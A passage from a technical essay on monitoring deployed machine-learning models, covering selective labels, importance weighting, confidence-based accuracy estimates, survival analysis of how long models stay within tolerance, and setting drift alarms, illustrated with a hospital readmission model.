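where both sums cover only the checked cases. Suppose the clerks check every flagged patient and a random tenth of the 860 others. Those 86 patients include, on average, two missed returns. Without weights, the model is right about 164 of 226 patients, or 73%. With weights, each unflagged patient counts ten times, so the estimate is (80 + 840)/1,000 = 92%. The two missed returns count as 20, which brings the estimated sensitivity back to 80%.

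The estimate is correct on average but can be far off in a given month. About one time in eight, the random tenth would contain no missed return, and the estimated sensitivity would be 100%.

The correction depends on two assumptions, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) sets out. First, every kind of case must have some chance of being checked. If the clerks never look up an unflagged patient, weighting cannot make up for the missing cases. Second, whether a case gets checked must depend only on its recorded features and chance. If patients who came back were half as easy to trace as patients who stayed well, the random tenth would include one missed return on average instead of two, and the estimated sensitivity would be about 89%.

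*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates cases in which the outcome affects who gets a label. The researchers set each patient's chance of getting a label, so they knew it. A hospital would have to estimate that chance, and could not do so from its records if the chance depends on the outcomes missing from them.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) shows how much an unrecorded factor can matter. It simulated models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, from electrocardiograms. A patient's chance of a confirming test depended on the model's input and on a second factor that the model never received. Models trained only on tested patients ranked patients the wrong way round. Weights calculated from the input made no difference, but weights that included the hidden factor restored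 a correct, though weak, ranking.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tests how faithfully a language model's answers follow its written reasoning. Evaluators often run such tests only on problems the model has solved, which can bias the result. The researchers also had the result for all problems, 50.7%, so they could check how well weighting corrects this bias. Weighting by the number of reasoning steps gave 56.4%, which removed only 23% of the bias, and a more flexible version removed 34%.

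A random audit avoids this guesswork because the auditor sets every $\pi_i$ in advance. When an audit isn't possible, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines weighting with a second model that predicts the missing outcomes. This kind of estimator is called doubly robust because only one of its two parts has to be right.

Some labels can never be observed. In neurological prognosis, a treatment decision can make it impossible to know how the patient would otherwise have fared, so *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements for the uncertain cases. Similarly, when a telephone call prevents a patient's return, the hospital can't observe that the patient would have returned without it. To correct for these calls, the hospital would have to know how much more often flagged patients get a call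 and how often a call prevents a return. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* varies the same two quantities to see how interventions affect a model's measured performance.

### Reweighting the old test cases

While it waits for labels, the hospital can reuse the ones it already has. Importance weighting gives each test case a weight equal to its share of current cases divided by its share at baseline. When the neighbouring hospital closes and the mix goes from 80/20 to 50/50, a group A patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a group B patient gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The model was right about 760 test patients in group A and 160 in group B, so

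$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{760 \times 0.625 + 160 \times 2.5}{1{,}000} = 87.5\%.$$

This equals the true figure, but the estimate now depends heavily on the 200 patients in group B. Statisticians express the loss of precision as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640.$$

The rule of thumb slightly understates the uncertainty here, because the model's results also vary more in group B. A direct calculation gives a 95% interval of 84.6% to 90.4%, so the hospital could not quite rule out that the model still meets its tolerance. If group B grew to 90% of cases, the effective sample would shrink to about 250. If the new patients were of a kind absent from the test, the method could not estimate how often the model is correct for them.

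With many features, an analyst can get the weights by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. A record's weight is the classifier's odds that the record is new, adjusted for the sizes of the two samples. If the samples have 1,000 patients each, group A has 800 old records and 500 new ones, so its weight is 500/800 = 0.625, as before.

Leest and colleagues point out that most estimators of this kind assume that $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed. If the change is a pure label shift, the analyst has to weight cases by their outcomes instead, and this choice can change whether the estimated accuracy is within the tolerance. Suppose the share of patients the model flags rises from 14% to 21.3%. If this is because more patients now resemble those it used to flag, while flagged and unflagged patients return as often as before, accuracy is 89.0%. If it is because the share of patients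 who return has doubled to 20%, while the model still flags 80% of them and 6.7% of the rest, accuracy is 90.7%, on the other side of the tolerance.

The flags alone cannot show which explanation is right, but knowing the direction of causation may. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) suggests assuming label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift when the inputs cause the outcome. A return to hospital probably involves causation in both directions.

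### Estimates from the model's own confidence

Many models attach a probability to each answer. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Its average confidence over a month is then an estimate of its accuracy for that month. If the hospital model gives 95% confidence to its answer for each patient in group A and 80% for each patient in group B, its average confidence is 92% at release and 87.5% after the neighbouring hospital closes.

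*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extends this to other measures by adding up the probabilities. If the 140 flagged patients have an average return probability of 57% and the 860 others have an average of 2.3%, about 80 flagged patients and 20 others should come back. Since about 80 of the 100 patients expected to return were flagged, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, and it can be calculated before any labels arrive.

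The tests used eight public datasets, in windows of 500 cases. On new cases from the original population, the reported error in estimated accuracy was never more than 0.41 percentage points. After a change of population, it ranged from 0.05 to 31.6 points. The worst case was a model for an online tutoring platform, whose accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6% while the estimate stayed at about 90%. For a model of hospital readmission, the error was 1.9 points, nearly the whole margin in the hospital example.

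The smallest of these figures are probably too low. They are reported as average absolute errors, and one is 0.01 points, but chance alone shifts the accuracy measured on 500 cases by about a point. Overestimates and underestimates seem to have cancelled out in the averages, so the error in a single month would usually be larger.

A model that is calibrated at release can still misestimate its accuracy later, even under pure covariate shift. A model that stated 92% for every patient would be perfectly calibrated on the old mix. After the closure its average confidence would still be 92%, but it would be right only 87.5% of the time. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, therefore recalibrate the model on importance-weighted test cases, which here would lower the stated 92% to 87.5%. They prove that the error in estimated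 accuracy cannot exceed the average calibration error that remains. In over 900 combinations of models and US census data, their method gave better estimates than the alternatives they tried. However, in synthetic tests by Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, plain average confidence often did best, and the ranking of methods depended heavily on the case.

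Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a model's current accuracy from its confidence scores, without requiring those scores to be calibrated. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a threshold so that the share of test cases scoring above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The estimate is the share of new cases that score above the same threshold.

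The method assumes that this share still matches accuracy when the cases change. In the hospital example, 92% of test patients must be above the threshold, but the share could be 97% in group A and 72% in group B. The estimate after the closure would then be 84.5%, which is three percentage points too low.

In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared several estimators on image datasets. The table gives average errors in percentage points, after calibration on the original data. Importance weighting used only the model's confidence rather than all the features.

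| Estimator | ImageNet, natural changes | CIFAR-10, artificial damage | Nonliving-26, new kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 6.5 | 10.2 | 31.5 |
| Average confidence | 6.0 | 11.9 | 29.9 |
| Disagreement between two models | 6.2 | 6.6 | 29.6 |
| ATC | 0.8 | 3.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was clearly the best of the four, but its error was about nine times the hospital's margin when the images showed varieties of object missing from the training data.

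### Agreement between models

The third row of the table is based on how often two copies of a network disagree when developers train them on the same data from different random starting points. The share of familiar cases on which the copies disagree is often close to each copy's error rate, so developers can estimate that rate without labels.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a related pattern across hundreds of networks. Their method works as follows:

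1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on old cases and on new cases.
2. Plot one rate against the other, on a scale that stretches percentages near 0 and 100, and fit a straight line.
3. If the points are close to the line, use the same line to convert a network's known accuracy on old cases into an estimate for new ones.

For a model with 92% accuracy on the old data in a collection of satellite images, the line fitted to agreement would give an estimated accuracy of 88.9% on the new data. The line fitted to true accuracy, which requires labels, would give 88.0%. The average error was 2 points or less on datasets where the pattern held. The pattern did not hold for images of cancer tissue or photographs from wildlife cameras, but the agreement points were also scattered on those datasets, so an analyst would have had reason not to trust the estimate.

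The two lines matched only for neural networks, not for random forests or linear models, which are common choices for tables of patient data. The method also assumes that the models don't make the same mistakes too often. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), models that rely on the same misleading feature agree more than their accuracy warrants. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) mentions a more practical drawback, the cost of training the extra models.

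Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, instead measure agreement with a reference that combines the deployed model with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. They argue that judging a model by its own outputs is unreliable because a shift amplifies its biases. A foundation model may have different biases, but it too learned from past data.

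### The estimate that stays at 92%

After the home visits begin, overall accuracy is 88%, but the frozen model states the same confidence as before.

| | Neighbouring hospital closes | Home visits begin |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 87.5% | 88% |
| Importance weighting | 87.5% | 92% |
| Average confidence | 87.5% | 92% |
| ATC, in the example above | 84.5% | 92% |

The four-point error is group A's five-point loss of calibration multiplied by the group's 80% share. Comparing models would not help either, since other models trained on the old records would still make similar predictions for these patients. Unlabelled data cannot reveal such a shift, and Garg and colleagues prove that an analyst can work out accuracy without new labels only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $P(Y \mid X)$. Solozobov adds that confidence-based estimates usually overstate accuracy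 when the right answers change.

One compromise is to estimate accuracy without labels and request labels only when the estimate becomes uncertain. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) does this for gradual change, and requests labels for the cases that contribute most to the uncertainty. This should reduce the number of labels needed, but it could miss the home visits, because the old labels for group A largely agree with one another and give no reason to doubt them. The hospital should therefore still request some labels for patients chosen at random. If the model is right about 88% of those patients but its average confidence in those answers is 92%, the hospital knows that its label-free estimates are no longer reliable.

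### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests on medical images were less encouraging than the best results from 2022. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect three conditions on each of three large public collections of chest X-rays, then estimated the models' performance on the other two collections. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 points on new images from the same collection and about 5 points on images from the other collections. The hospital model has a margin of two points, so an error of 5 points is too large to judge whether the model still meets its tolerance.

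In a further experiment, the researchers added white bars to the images, mostly those of ill patients, so that the model learned to rely on the bars. When they removed the correlation between bars and illness, the model's accuracy fell. The estimators' accuracy estimates also fell, but by less. All the estimators performed poorly when the researchers changed only how common the disease was, from 38% to values between 5% and 95%.

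Garg and colleagues found a large benefit from extra calibration, but Flühmann and colleagues later found no clear benefit. This may be partly because Flühmann and colleagues tested yes/no models, and Garg and colleagues note that the usual calibration method does not change the effective ATC threshold when there are only two possible answers.

Estimates of measures other than accuracy are much worse. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single correction for all classes can make average confidence match overall accuracy without fixing either error. They calibrate each class separately, and tested this on 197 shifts in photographs and images of skin lesions. The table gives errors in percentage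 points, averaged over several estimators.

| Measure | One correction for all classes | Separate correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| AUROC | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Sensitivity | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 31.2 | 27.0 |

Separate calibration helps, but an estimate that is off by 15 percentage points would still put a true sensitivity of 80% at 65% or 95%. Combining several confidence scores gave the most accurate estimates in the tests.

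Outside medicine, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a method that measures how far a detector's outputs have moved from the mix of labels in its training data. The second method was less sensitive to shift, and most of its errors were below 10 points. Estimates this accurate might reveal that a detector has stopped working, but not that it has become slightly worse.

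### When accuracy gives the wrong verdict

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy could lead the hospital to the wrong decision. The table uses the earlier costs of £1,400 for a missed return and £200 for a needless flag. At those costs, the model is worth keeping only if its errors cost £50,000 or less per 1,000 patients, 100 of whom come back.

| Situation | Missed returns | Needless flags | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Cost of errors |
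|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 20 | 60 | 92% | 80% | £40,000 |
| More missed returns | 40 | 40 | 92% | 60% | £64,000 |
| More needless flags | 5 | 105 | 89% | 95% | £28,000 |
| Model flags nobody | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0% | £140,000 |

A model that flags nobody just meets the 90% tolerance, because nine in ten patients stay well. The model with 105 needless flags fails to meet it but is the cheapest of the four. The ward might still have too few nurses to make the extra calls, which is a reason to report the number of flags as well.

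Auditing sensitivity takes more checking than auditing accuracy because only the patients who come back count towards sensitivity. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection as before, takes about 109 returning patients. To find that many, the clerks would have to check about 1,090 patients, nearly as many as for a two-point fall in accuracy.

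Calibration matters most when staff use the probabilities themselves. At these costs, flagging a patient is worthwhile if the chance of return is above 12.5%, where the expected cost of a missed return equals that of a needless flag. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 10% chance, but home care has become scarcer and 20% of them now come back. "No" is still the more accurate prediction for each patient, but leaving one unflagged now costs £280 on average, compared with £160 for flagging one.

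## Estimating how long outputs stay correct

An audit covers one period, so the hospital also has to decide when to audit again and how long it can rely on the model in between. Both decisions depend on the time within tolerance, which runs from deployment or the last update until performance first falls below the tolerance. For the hospital model, it ends in the first month with true accuracy below 90%. A recovery in the spring doesn't extend it, because the patients who went home that winter still got the worse predictions.

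### Testing on successively later periods

Before deployment, an analyst can estimate the time within tolerance from old records, with a temporal back-test:

1. Choose a past date and train a model only on records from before it.
2. Freeze the model and measure its accuracy in each later month.
3. Note the first month below the tolerance, or note that the records ran out first.
4. Repeat from other starting dates.

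Suppose the hospital has five years of records, trains each model on one year and tests it on the next two. If it moves the starting date by a month at a time, it gets 25 runs. These runs overlap, so they contain much less information than 25 separate trials. For example, a fault in the first month of the fourth year would be in the test period of 24 of the 25 runs.

Analysts usually test a model by splitting all the records at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then contain cases from every month, so analysts test the model on a period it has already learned from. The result estimates accuracy on the day of release. Anyone who assumes that this accuracy will last is treating the time within tolerance as unlimited.

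A random split can greatly overstate how well a model will perform on later data. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that predicts how strongly a drug binds to its target. The model's average score was 0.724 when the training data came from the whole period, but 0.357 when it was trained only on data from 2013 to 2016 and tested on later years. For a model that classified rainfall, the same two scores were 47.6% and 46.1%, so a random split would have overstated its performance only slightly.

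A back-test also has to use the labels available at the time. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) studies models that look for security vulnerabilities in software. Code considered safe this year may turn out to be vulnerable next year, so training on today's corrected labels gives a model information that wasn't available at the time. When the researchers tested the models against the labels known at the next date, they found no significant trend in performance, even though the training data grew each year.

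After deployment, the hospital can audit the live model repeatedly, but chance makes accuracy appear to fall below the tolerated level too early. If true accuracy stays at 91% and the hospital labels all 1,000 patients each month, measured accuracy will be below 90% in about one month in eight. The chance of at least one such month in a year is nearly 80%. A slow decline is also hard to confirm in time. If accuracy falls by 0.25 points a month, the hospital needs about nine months of results before the slope is clearly different from zero, and by then accuracy is already below the tolerated level. Back-tests can cover many more months, but they leave out the live software and the effects of using the model.

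### Gradual decline and abrupt failure

At that rate of decline, accuracy goes from 92% to 90% in 8 months. In a different pattern, accuracy stays at 92% until something breaks, such as the software that prepares the inputs, and the chance of a break is 5% in each month. The share of systems still within tolerance after $t$ months is then

$$S(t) = 0.95^t.$$

After a year, 54% of the systems have not yet failed. Half have failed after 13.5 months, and the average time to failure is 20 months because a few systems last a very long time.

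| Months since release | Accuracy, gradual decline | Share within tolerance, abrupt failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 81% |
| 8 | 90% | 66% |
| 12 | 89% | 54% |
| 24 | 86% | 29% |

When a model declines gradually, its age is a good predictor of when it will fail, and half the margin is gone by month 4. If the chance of failure is constant, a system that has lasted two years is as likely to fail next month as one released yesterday, so replacing it at two years gains nothing.

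Averaging over many systems can make sudden drops in accuracy look like gradual decline. Suppose each break cuts a system's accuracy from 92% to 80%. If 54% of the systems are still at 92% a year after release and 46% are at 80%, the average is 86.5%. Plotted monthly, the average falls smoothly, even though the accuracy of each affected system dropped suddenly.

### Survival analysis

Statisticians developed survival analysis for medical trials, in which some patients are still alive when the trial ends, so their full survival times are unknown. Records of deployed models can be incomplete in the same way, because hospitals often retrain a model before it fails. Such a record is "censored", meaning that the analyst knows only that the model lasted at least until it was retrained.

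Say that ten hospitals start to use copies of the model. One copy fails in month 3. After month 6, three hospitals retrain copies that are still within tolerance. Two more copies fail in month 8, and the other four are still within tolerance after a year. Counting the retrained copies as failures gives a one-year survival of 40%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each copy for as long as someone was observing it:

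$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of failures at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number of copies still under observation just before it. One of ten failed in month 3 and two of six in month 8, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.667 = 60%.

The estimator assumes that the retrained copies would have lasted about as long as the others. If the three hospitals retrained because accuracy had slipped to 90.5%, the 60% estimate is too optimistic. The analyst should therefore at least record why each hospital retrained.

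If the monthly chance of failure is constant, an even simpler way to estimate it is to divide the number of failures by the total months of observation. The ten copies were observed for a total of 85 months and had three failures, which gives a 3.5% chance of failure a month and a median time within tolerance of about 20 months. Because there were only three failures, the 95% interval for the monthly chance is wide, from 0.7% to 10.3%, which corresponds to a median of anywhere from 7 months to nearly eight years.

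The analyst also learns of a failure only at the next audit. A model that passes an audit in month 6 and fails one in month 9 left the tolerance at some point between the two. Always recording the failure as month 9 overstates the time within tolerance by about a month and a half on average, not counting any delay in the labels. Instead, the analyst can fit the survival model to the chance of failing within the interval, $S(6) - S(9)$, which is 10.5% if the monthly chance of failure is 5%. When audits are regular, the monthly survival rate is easy to calculate. If 86% of the systems that pass one quarterly audit also pass the next, then about 95% survive each month, since $0.86^{1/3} \approx 0.95$. This method misses any fault that begins and ends between two audits.

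### Studies from 2017 to 2022

Estimates of how long models last depend heavily on what researchers count as degradation. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. They applied a linear model, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network to each of 32 datasets, which covered the weather in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 shares. They simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training a model on a year of data up to a random date and testing it a random number of days later. To measure degradation, they divided the model's mean squared error at that age by its error at training.

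The paper gives no cut-off for the 91%, so a small rise in error may count as much as a collapse. In a later analysis, a model counts as accurate until its error doubles. For a yes/no model scored 0 or 1, the mean squared error is the error rate, so the hospital model's accuracy could drop nearly to 84% and the model would still count as accurate. That analysis also gives the chance that a model is accurate at a given age. A model that fails every winter and recovers every spring would do well on this measure in summer, even though its time within tolerance ended in the first winter.

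Vela and colleagues kept only combinations with good initial accuracy and datasets without sudden jumps in the quantity being predicted. Their aim of studying ageing in stable conditions was sensible, but they did not take a random sample of deployed systems. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise notes that the 91% figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

I am less convinced by their conclusion that ageing is separate from drift and caused by the models themselves. A frozen model gives the same output for the same input, so only drift can make it lastingly worse. Starting the models on random dates doesn't remove continuous drift. A random forest, for instance, predicts by averaging past values, so it can't forecast a share price higher than any in its training year. The experiments do show that the same drift can degrade one model but not another. On one dataset,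 a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while the linear model stayed accurate throughout.

The charts also show models whose typical error hardly changed while the gap between good and bad runs widened. The error of other models rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even when they predicted delays less than an hour ahead. A weather model trained on three months of data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

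Whether a clinical model appears to degrade can depend on the measure used. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75 throughout, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). But they increasingly overestimated risk. Kidney injuries fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2% over the period, so a model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have been about a quarter too high by the end.

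A hospital could have kept the models for nine years if it used them only to rank patients, but it would have had to act sooner if it used the probabilities. How soon depended on the method, because the overprediction grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. A companion study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018), found that only the neural network kept its calibration from 2007 to 2013. But *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression kept its calibration over time better than random forests or boosted trees did.

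Van Calster and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Surgeons were operating on older patients, which raised the predictions, but fewer patients with a given score were dying. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

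*Wild-Time* applies one design to six tasks. Yao and colleagues trained ordinary models on the earlier years of each dataset, then compared how well they did on unused cases from those years and on cases from later years.

| Task | Later test period | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photographs | 1970–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 2016–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
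| Readmission within 15 days | From 2014 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | From 2014 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Topic of a news headline | After 2015 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a scientific preprint, from its title | Up to 2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

These falls in performance can't be used to estimate how often models degrade, because Yao and colleagues included a dataset only if performance fell substantially and gradually. They left out the rainfall data because performance did not clearly drop, and the drug data because it dropped suddenly. The hospital tasks also can't give a precise time within tolerance, since the records give the year of admission only to within three years. For predicting deaths in hospital, the AUROC in later years had a standard deviation of nine points between runs that differed only in random seed, so two models that perform similarly at release could stay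 within tolerance for very different lengths of time. None of the 12 more elaborate training methods that Yao and colleagues tried was consistently better than ordinary training.

### Longitudinal studies from 2025 and 2026

*Validation is not enough* provides the fullest recent evidence on deployed systems. It follows four clinical systems at one organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. A calibration slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread out correctly, and a lower slope means they are too extreme.

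| System | AUROC before release | AUROC from month 6 | Slope before release | Slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Thirty-day outcome from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

All four systems got worse, but which of them "failed" would have depended on the tolerance. If the organisation had allowed an AUROC loss of up to 0.03, only the outpatient system would have passed. If it had instead required a calibration slope of at least 0.8, the scan system would have passed too, despite losing the most AUROC. Calibration also worsened sooner, with the average slope falling by 0.08 in the first three months while AUROC fell by only 0.01.

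The study left out any system that staff had retrained or adjusted, whereas a survival analysis would have included those systems up to the date of the change. If staff had intervened where the decline was fastest, the four remaining systems make the decline look milder than it was. The cause is also somewhat uncertain, because the predicted risks became too high on average, which would also happen if staff acted on the warnings and prevented some of the outcomes. Loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing inputs than with changes in patient demographics, which suggests that the timing depended on how this organisation recorded its data. Another hospital with the same models might see a different decline.

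Two other studies from 2026 found that outputs stayed correct for much less time. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) tests a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The test covers three six-month periods, each starting a month after the last. The model met its targets in the first two periods and missed them in the third, but the share of its warnings that were right had already fallen sharply in the second. Neither the population stability index nor the number of missing values explained that fall. The paper puts the model's "time horizon" at up to five months (in work on AI agents, this term refers to the length of task an agent can complete).

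*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) uses a classifier trained to predict engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. Random guessing scores 0.5, so by the end the classifier tended to rank questions the wrong way round. A version retrained every quarter did much better.

A model for suicide risk aged far more slowly. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares each old model with a "newborn" one trained in the year of the test, which separates the ageing of the model from any change in how hard the task is. A standard model trained on pooled data had lost 5.1% of its AUROC at two years and 12.1% at eight. The paper's own method lost 2.6% and 7.7%. A third method lost the least at eight years, 5.2%, but its worst AUROC when new was only 0.721, compared with 0.833 for the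 paper's method. A low AUROC has less room to fall, so a small relative decline can hide a model that was never good enough. The hospital's fixed tolerance of 90% avoids this problem.

Reviewers can draw different conclusions from the same data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* reports that models predicting death in hospital from 1.83 million patient records in Maryland can remain effective for over a year. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes what appears to be the same study but emphasises a decline in performance that was most noticeable at one year, when AUROC and accuracy were significantly worse. Both can be right, because with so many records a decline can be statistically significant and still leave a model useful.

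### Models that stayed stable

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) found little degradation in model performance over time. They trained models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. They then tested the six models on data from later years, up to 2021. No model's AUROC differed significantly between years, and alerts did not surge during the COVID-19 pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to change the estimated benefit of acting on the predictions.

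A result of "no significant difference" is stronger evidence of stable performance for some of these models than for others. For kidney injury at the community hospital, AUROC was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021, and a fall of more than about 0.015 would have been significant. Sepsis was about eleven times rarer there, so by a rough calculation the sepsis model's AUROC could have fallen by 0.05 without the test detecting it.

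*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracks forecasts of processor and memory use on eight machines. In most of the 16 series, the error stayed roughly constant, with no general decline in accuracy. But on one machine the error jumped in the first weeks and later returned to normal, and on another it rose suddenly between weeks 20 and 25. An operator who had watched the second machine for 19 weeks would have had no reason to expect the rise.

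### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the hospital model has been within tolerance for 24 months. If the monthly chance of an abrupt failure were 5%, a record this clean would still happen 29% of the time. The largest monthly chance $h$ that is compatible with $n$ clean months, at 95% confidence, comes from

$$(1-h)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{or roughly}\quad h \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 24 months, $h$ is about 12%. At that rate, the chance of the model failing within the next year is nearly 80%. To show that the monthly chance is below 1%, the hospital would need about 300 months without a failure, or 25 years. Twenty-five hospitals could collect 300 months of data in one year, but the months would count as separate evidence only if the hospitals' failures were independent. If they all use the same records software, one bad update could break every copy of the model on the same day.

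A stable accuracy record is no better than a variable one for estimating the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet. If accuracy stayed between 91.8% and 92.2% for two years, the hospital has good evidence against a steady decline of 0.25 points a month, but almost none about the chance of such an event.

Past stability is stronger evidence of future stability when systems differ and nobody knows which kind they have. Suppose half of all systems are fragile, with a 10% monthly chance of failure, and half are robust, with a 1% chance. A new system has a 5.5% chance of failing in its first month. After 24 months without a failure, the chance that it is robust has risen from 50% to 91%, and its chance of failing in the next month has dropped to 1.8%. Each system's risk stayed constant, and only the hospital's knowledge of it improved. This reasoning assumes that the next two years will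 bring the same kinds of events as the last two.

In the Scottish mammography case, no number of months of steady recall rates from the Mia system before the scanner upgrade would have predicted the upgrade's effect. It therefore makes sense to count exposure in events as well as months. If the hospital model has worked through three updates of the records software without failing, the same formula with $n = 3$ still allows a 63% chance of failure at the next one. The hospital could learn more by running a few hundred old records through the new software before the switch and checking whether the model's answers change.

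## Setting alarms and responding to them

The hospital knows the date of a records-software update in advance and can test the model that day. Most changes come without notice, so the hospital needs an alarm and must decide how much evidence should trigger it. An alarm that needs little evidence often goes off when nothing has changed, while one that needs a lot can miss a small change for months, during which patients get worse predictions.

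Suppose the hospital labels all 1,000 patients each month, and the alarm goes off when that month's accuracy is below a fixed limit. The waits in the table don't include the thirty days it takes to get the labels.

| Limit | Average time between false alarms at 92% | Average wait after a fall to 90% | Average wait after a fall to 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.6% | 20 months | 1.4 months | 1.0 months |
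| 90.0% | 8 years | 2.0 months | 1.0 months |
| 89.3% | 100 years | 4.3 months | 1.1 months |

The strictest limit almost eliminates false alarms and barely delays detection of a four-point drop, but it triples the time needed to detect a two-point drop. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds the same pattern for a more general detector, whose expected delay shrinks as the rise in the error rate grows.

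The right limit depends on what staff do when the alarm goes off. At the costs used earlier, a model at 92% saves £10 per patient compared with the ward staff's own predictions, so suspending it by mistake for a month wastes £10,000. If the alarm only prompts an analyst to spend a morning checking the data, a false alarm costs much less, and the hospital can use the looser limit.

### Many tests on the same day

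Few hospitals would monitor a single number. If an analyst tests 20 independent features every day at the 5% level and none of them has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% allowance equally among the 20 features, so each is tested at 0.25% and the chance of at least one false alarm falls to $1 - 0.9975^{20}$, about 5%. Each test then needs about 1.9 times as many cases to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same change. If the features are correlated, the false alarms fall on fewer days, and the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

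False alarms on 5% of days still add up to about 18 a year. To reduce that to about one, the analyst would have to run each test at a significance level of 0.014%, which requires 2.8 times as many cases as the original 5% test. Testing fewer features, or testing weekly, may be better.

### Repeated looks at growing data

An ordinary significance test keeps its 5% false alarm rate only if the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. Repeating the test as labels accumulate, and stopping at the first significant result, raises that rate. With ten equally spaced tests on a growing sample, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain.

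Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the effect of repeated checking with a weighted coin and an ordinary bound that should fail 10% of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it at one fixed sample size. When they rechecked it as the sample grew towards 1,000, the share of runs with at least one failure soon exceeded 10%.

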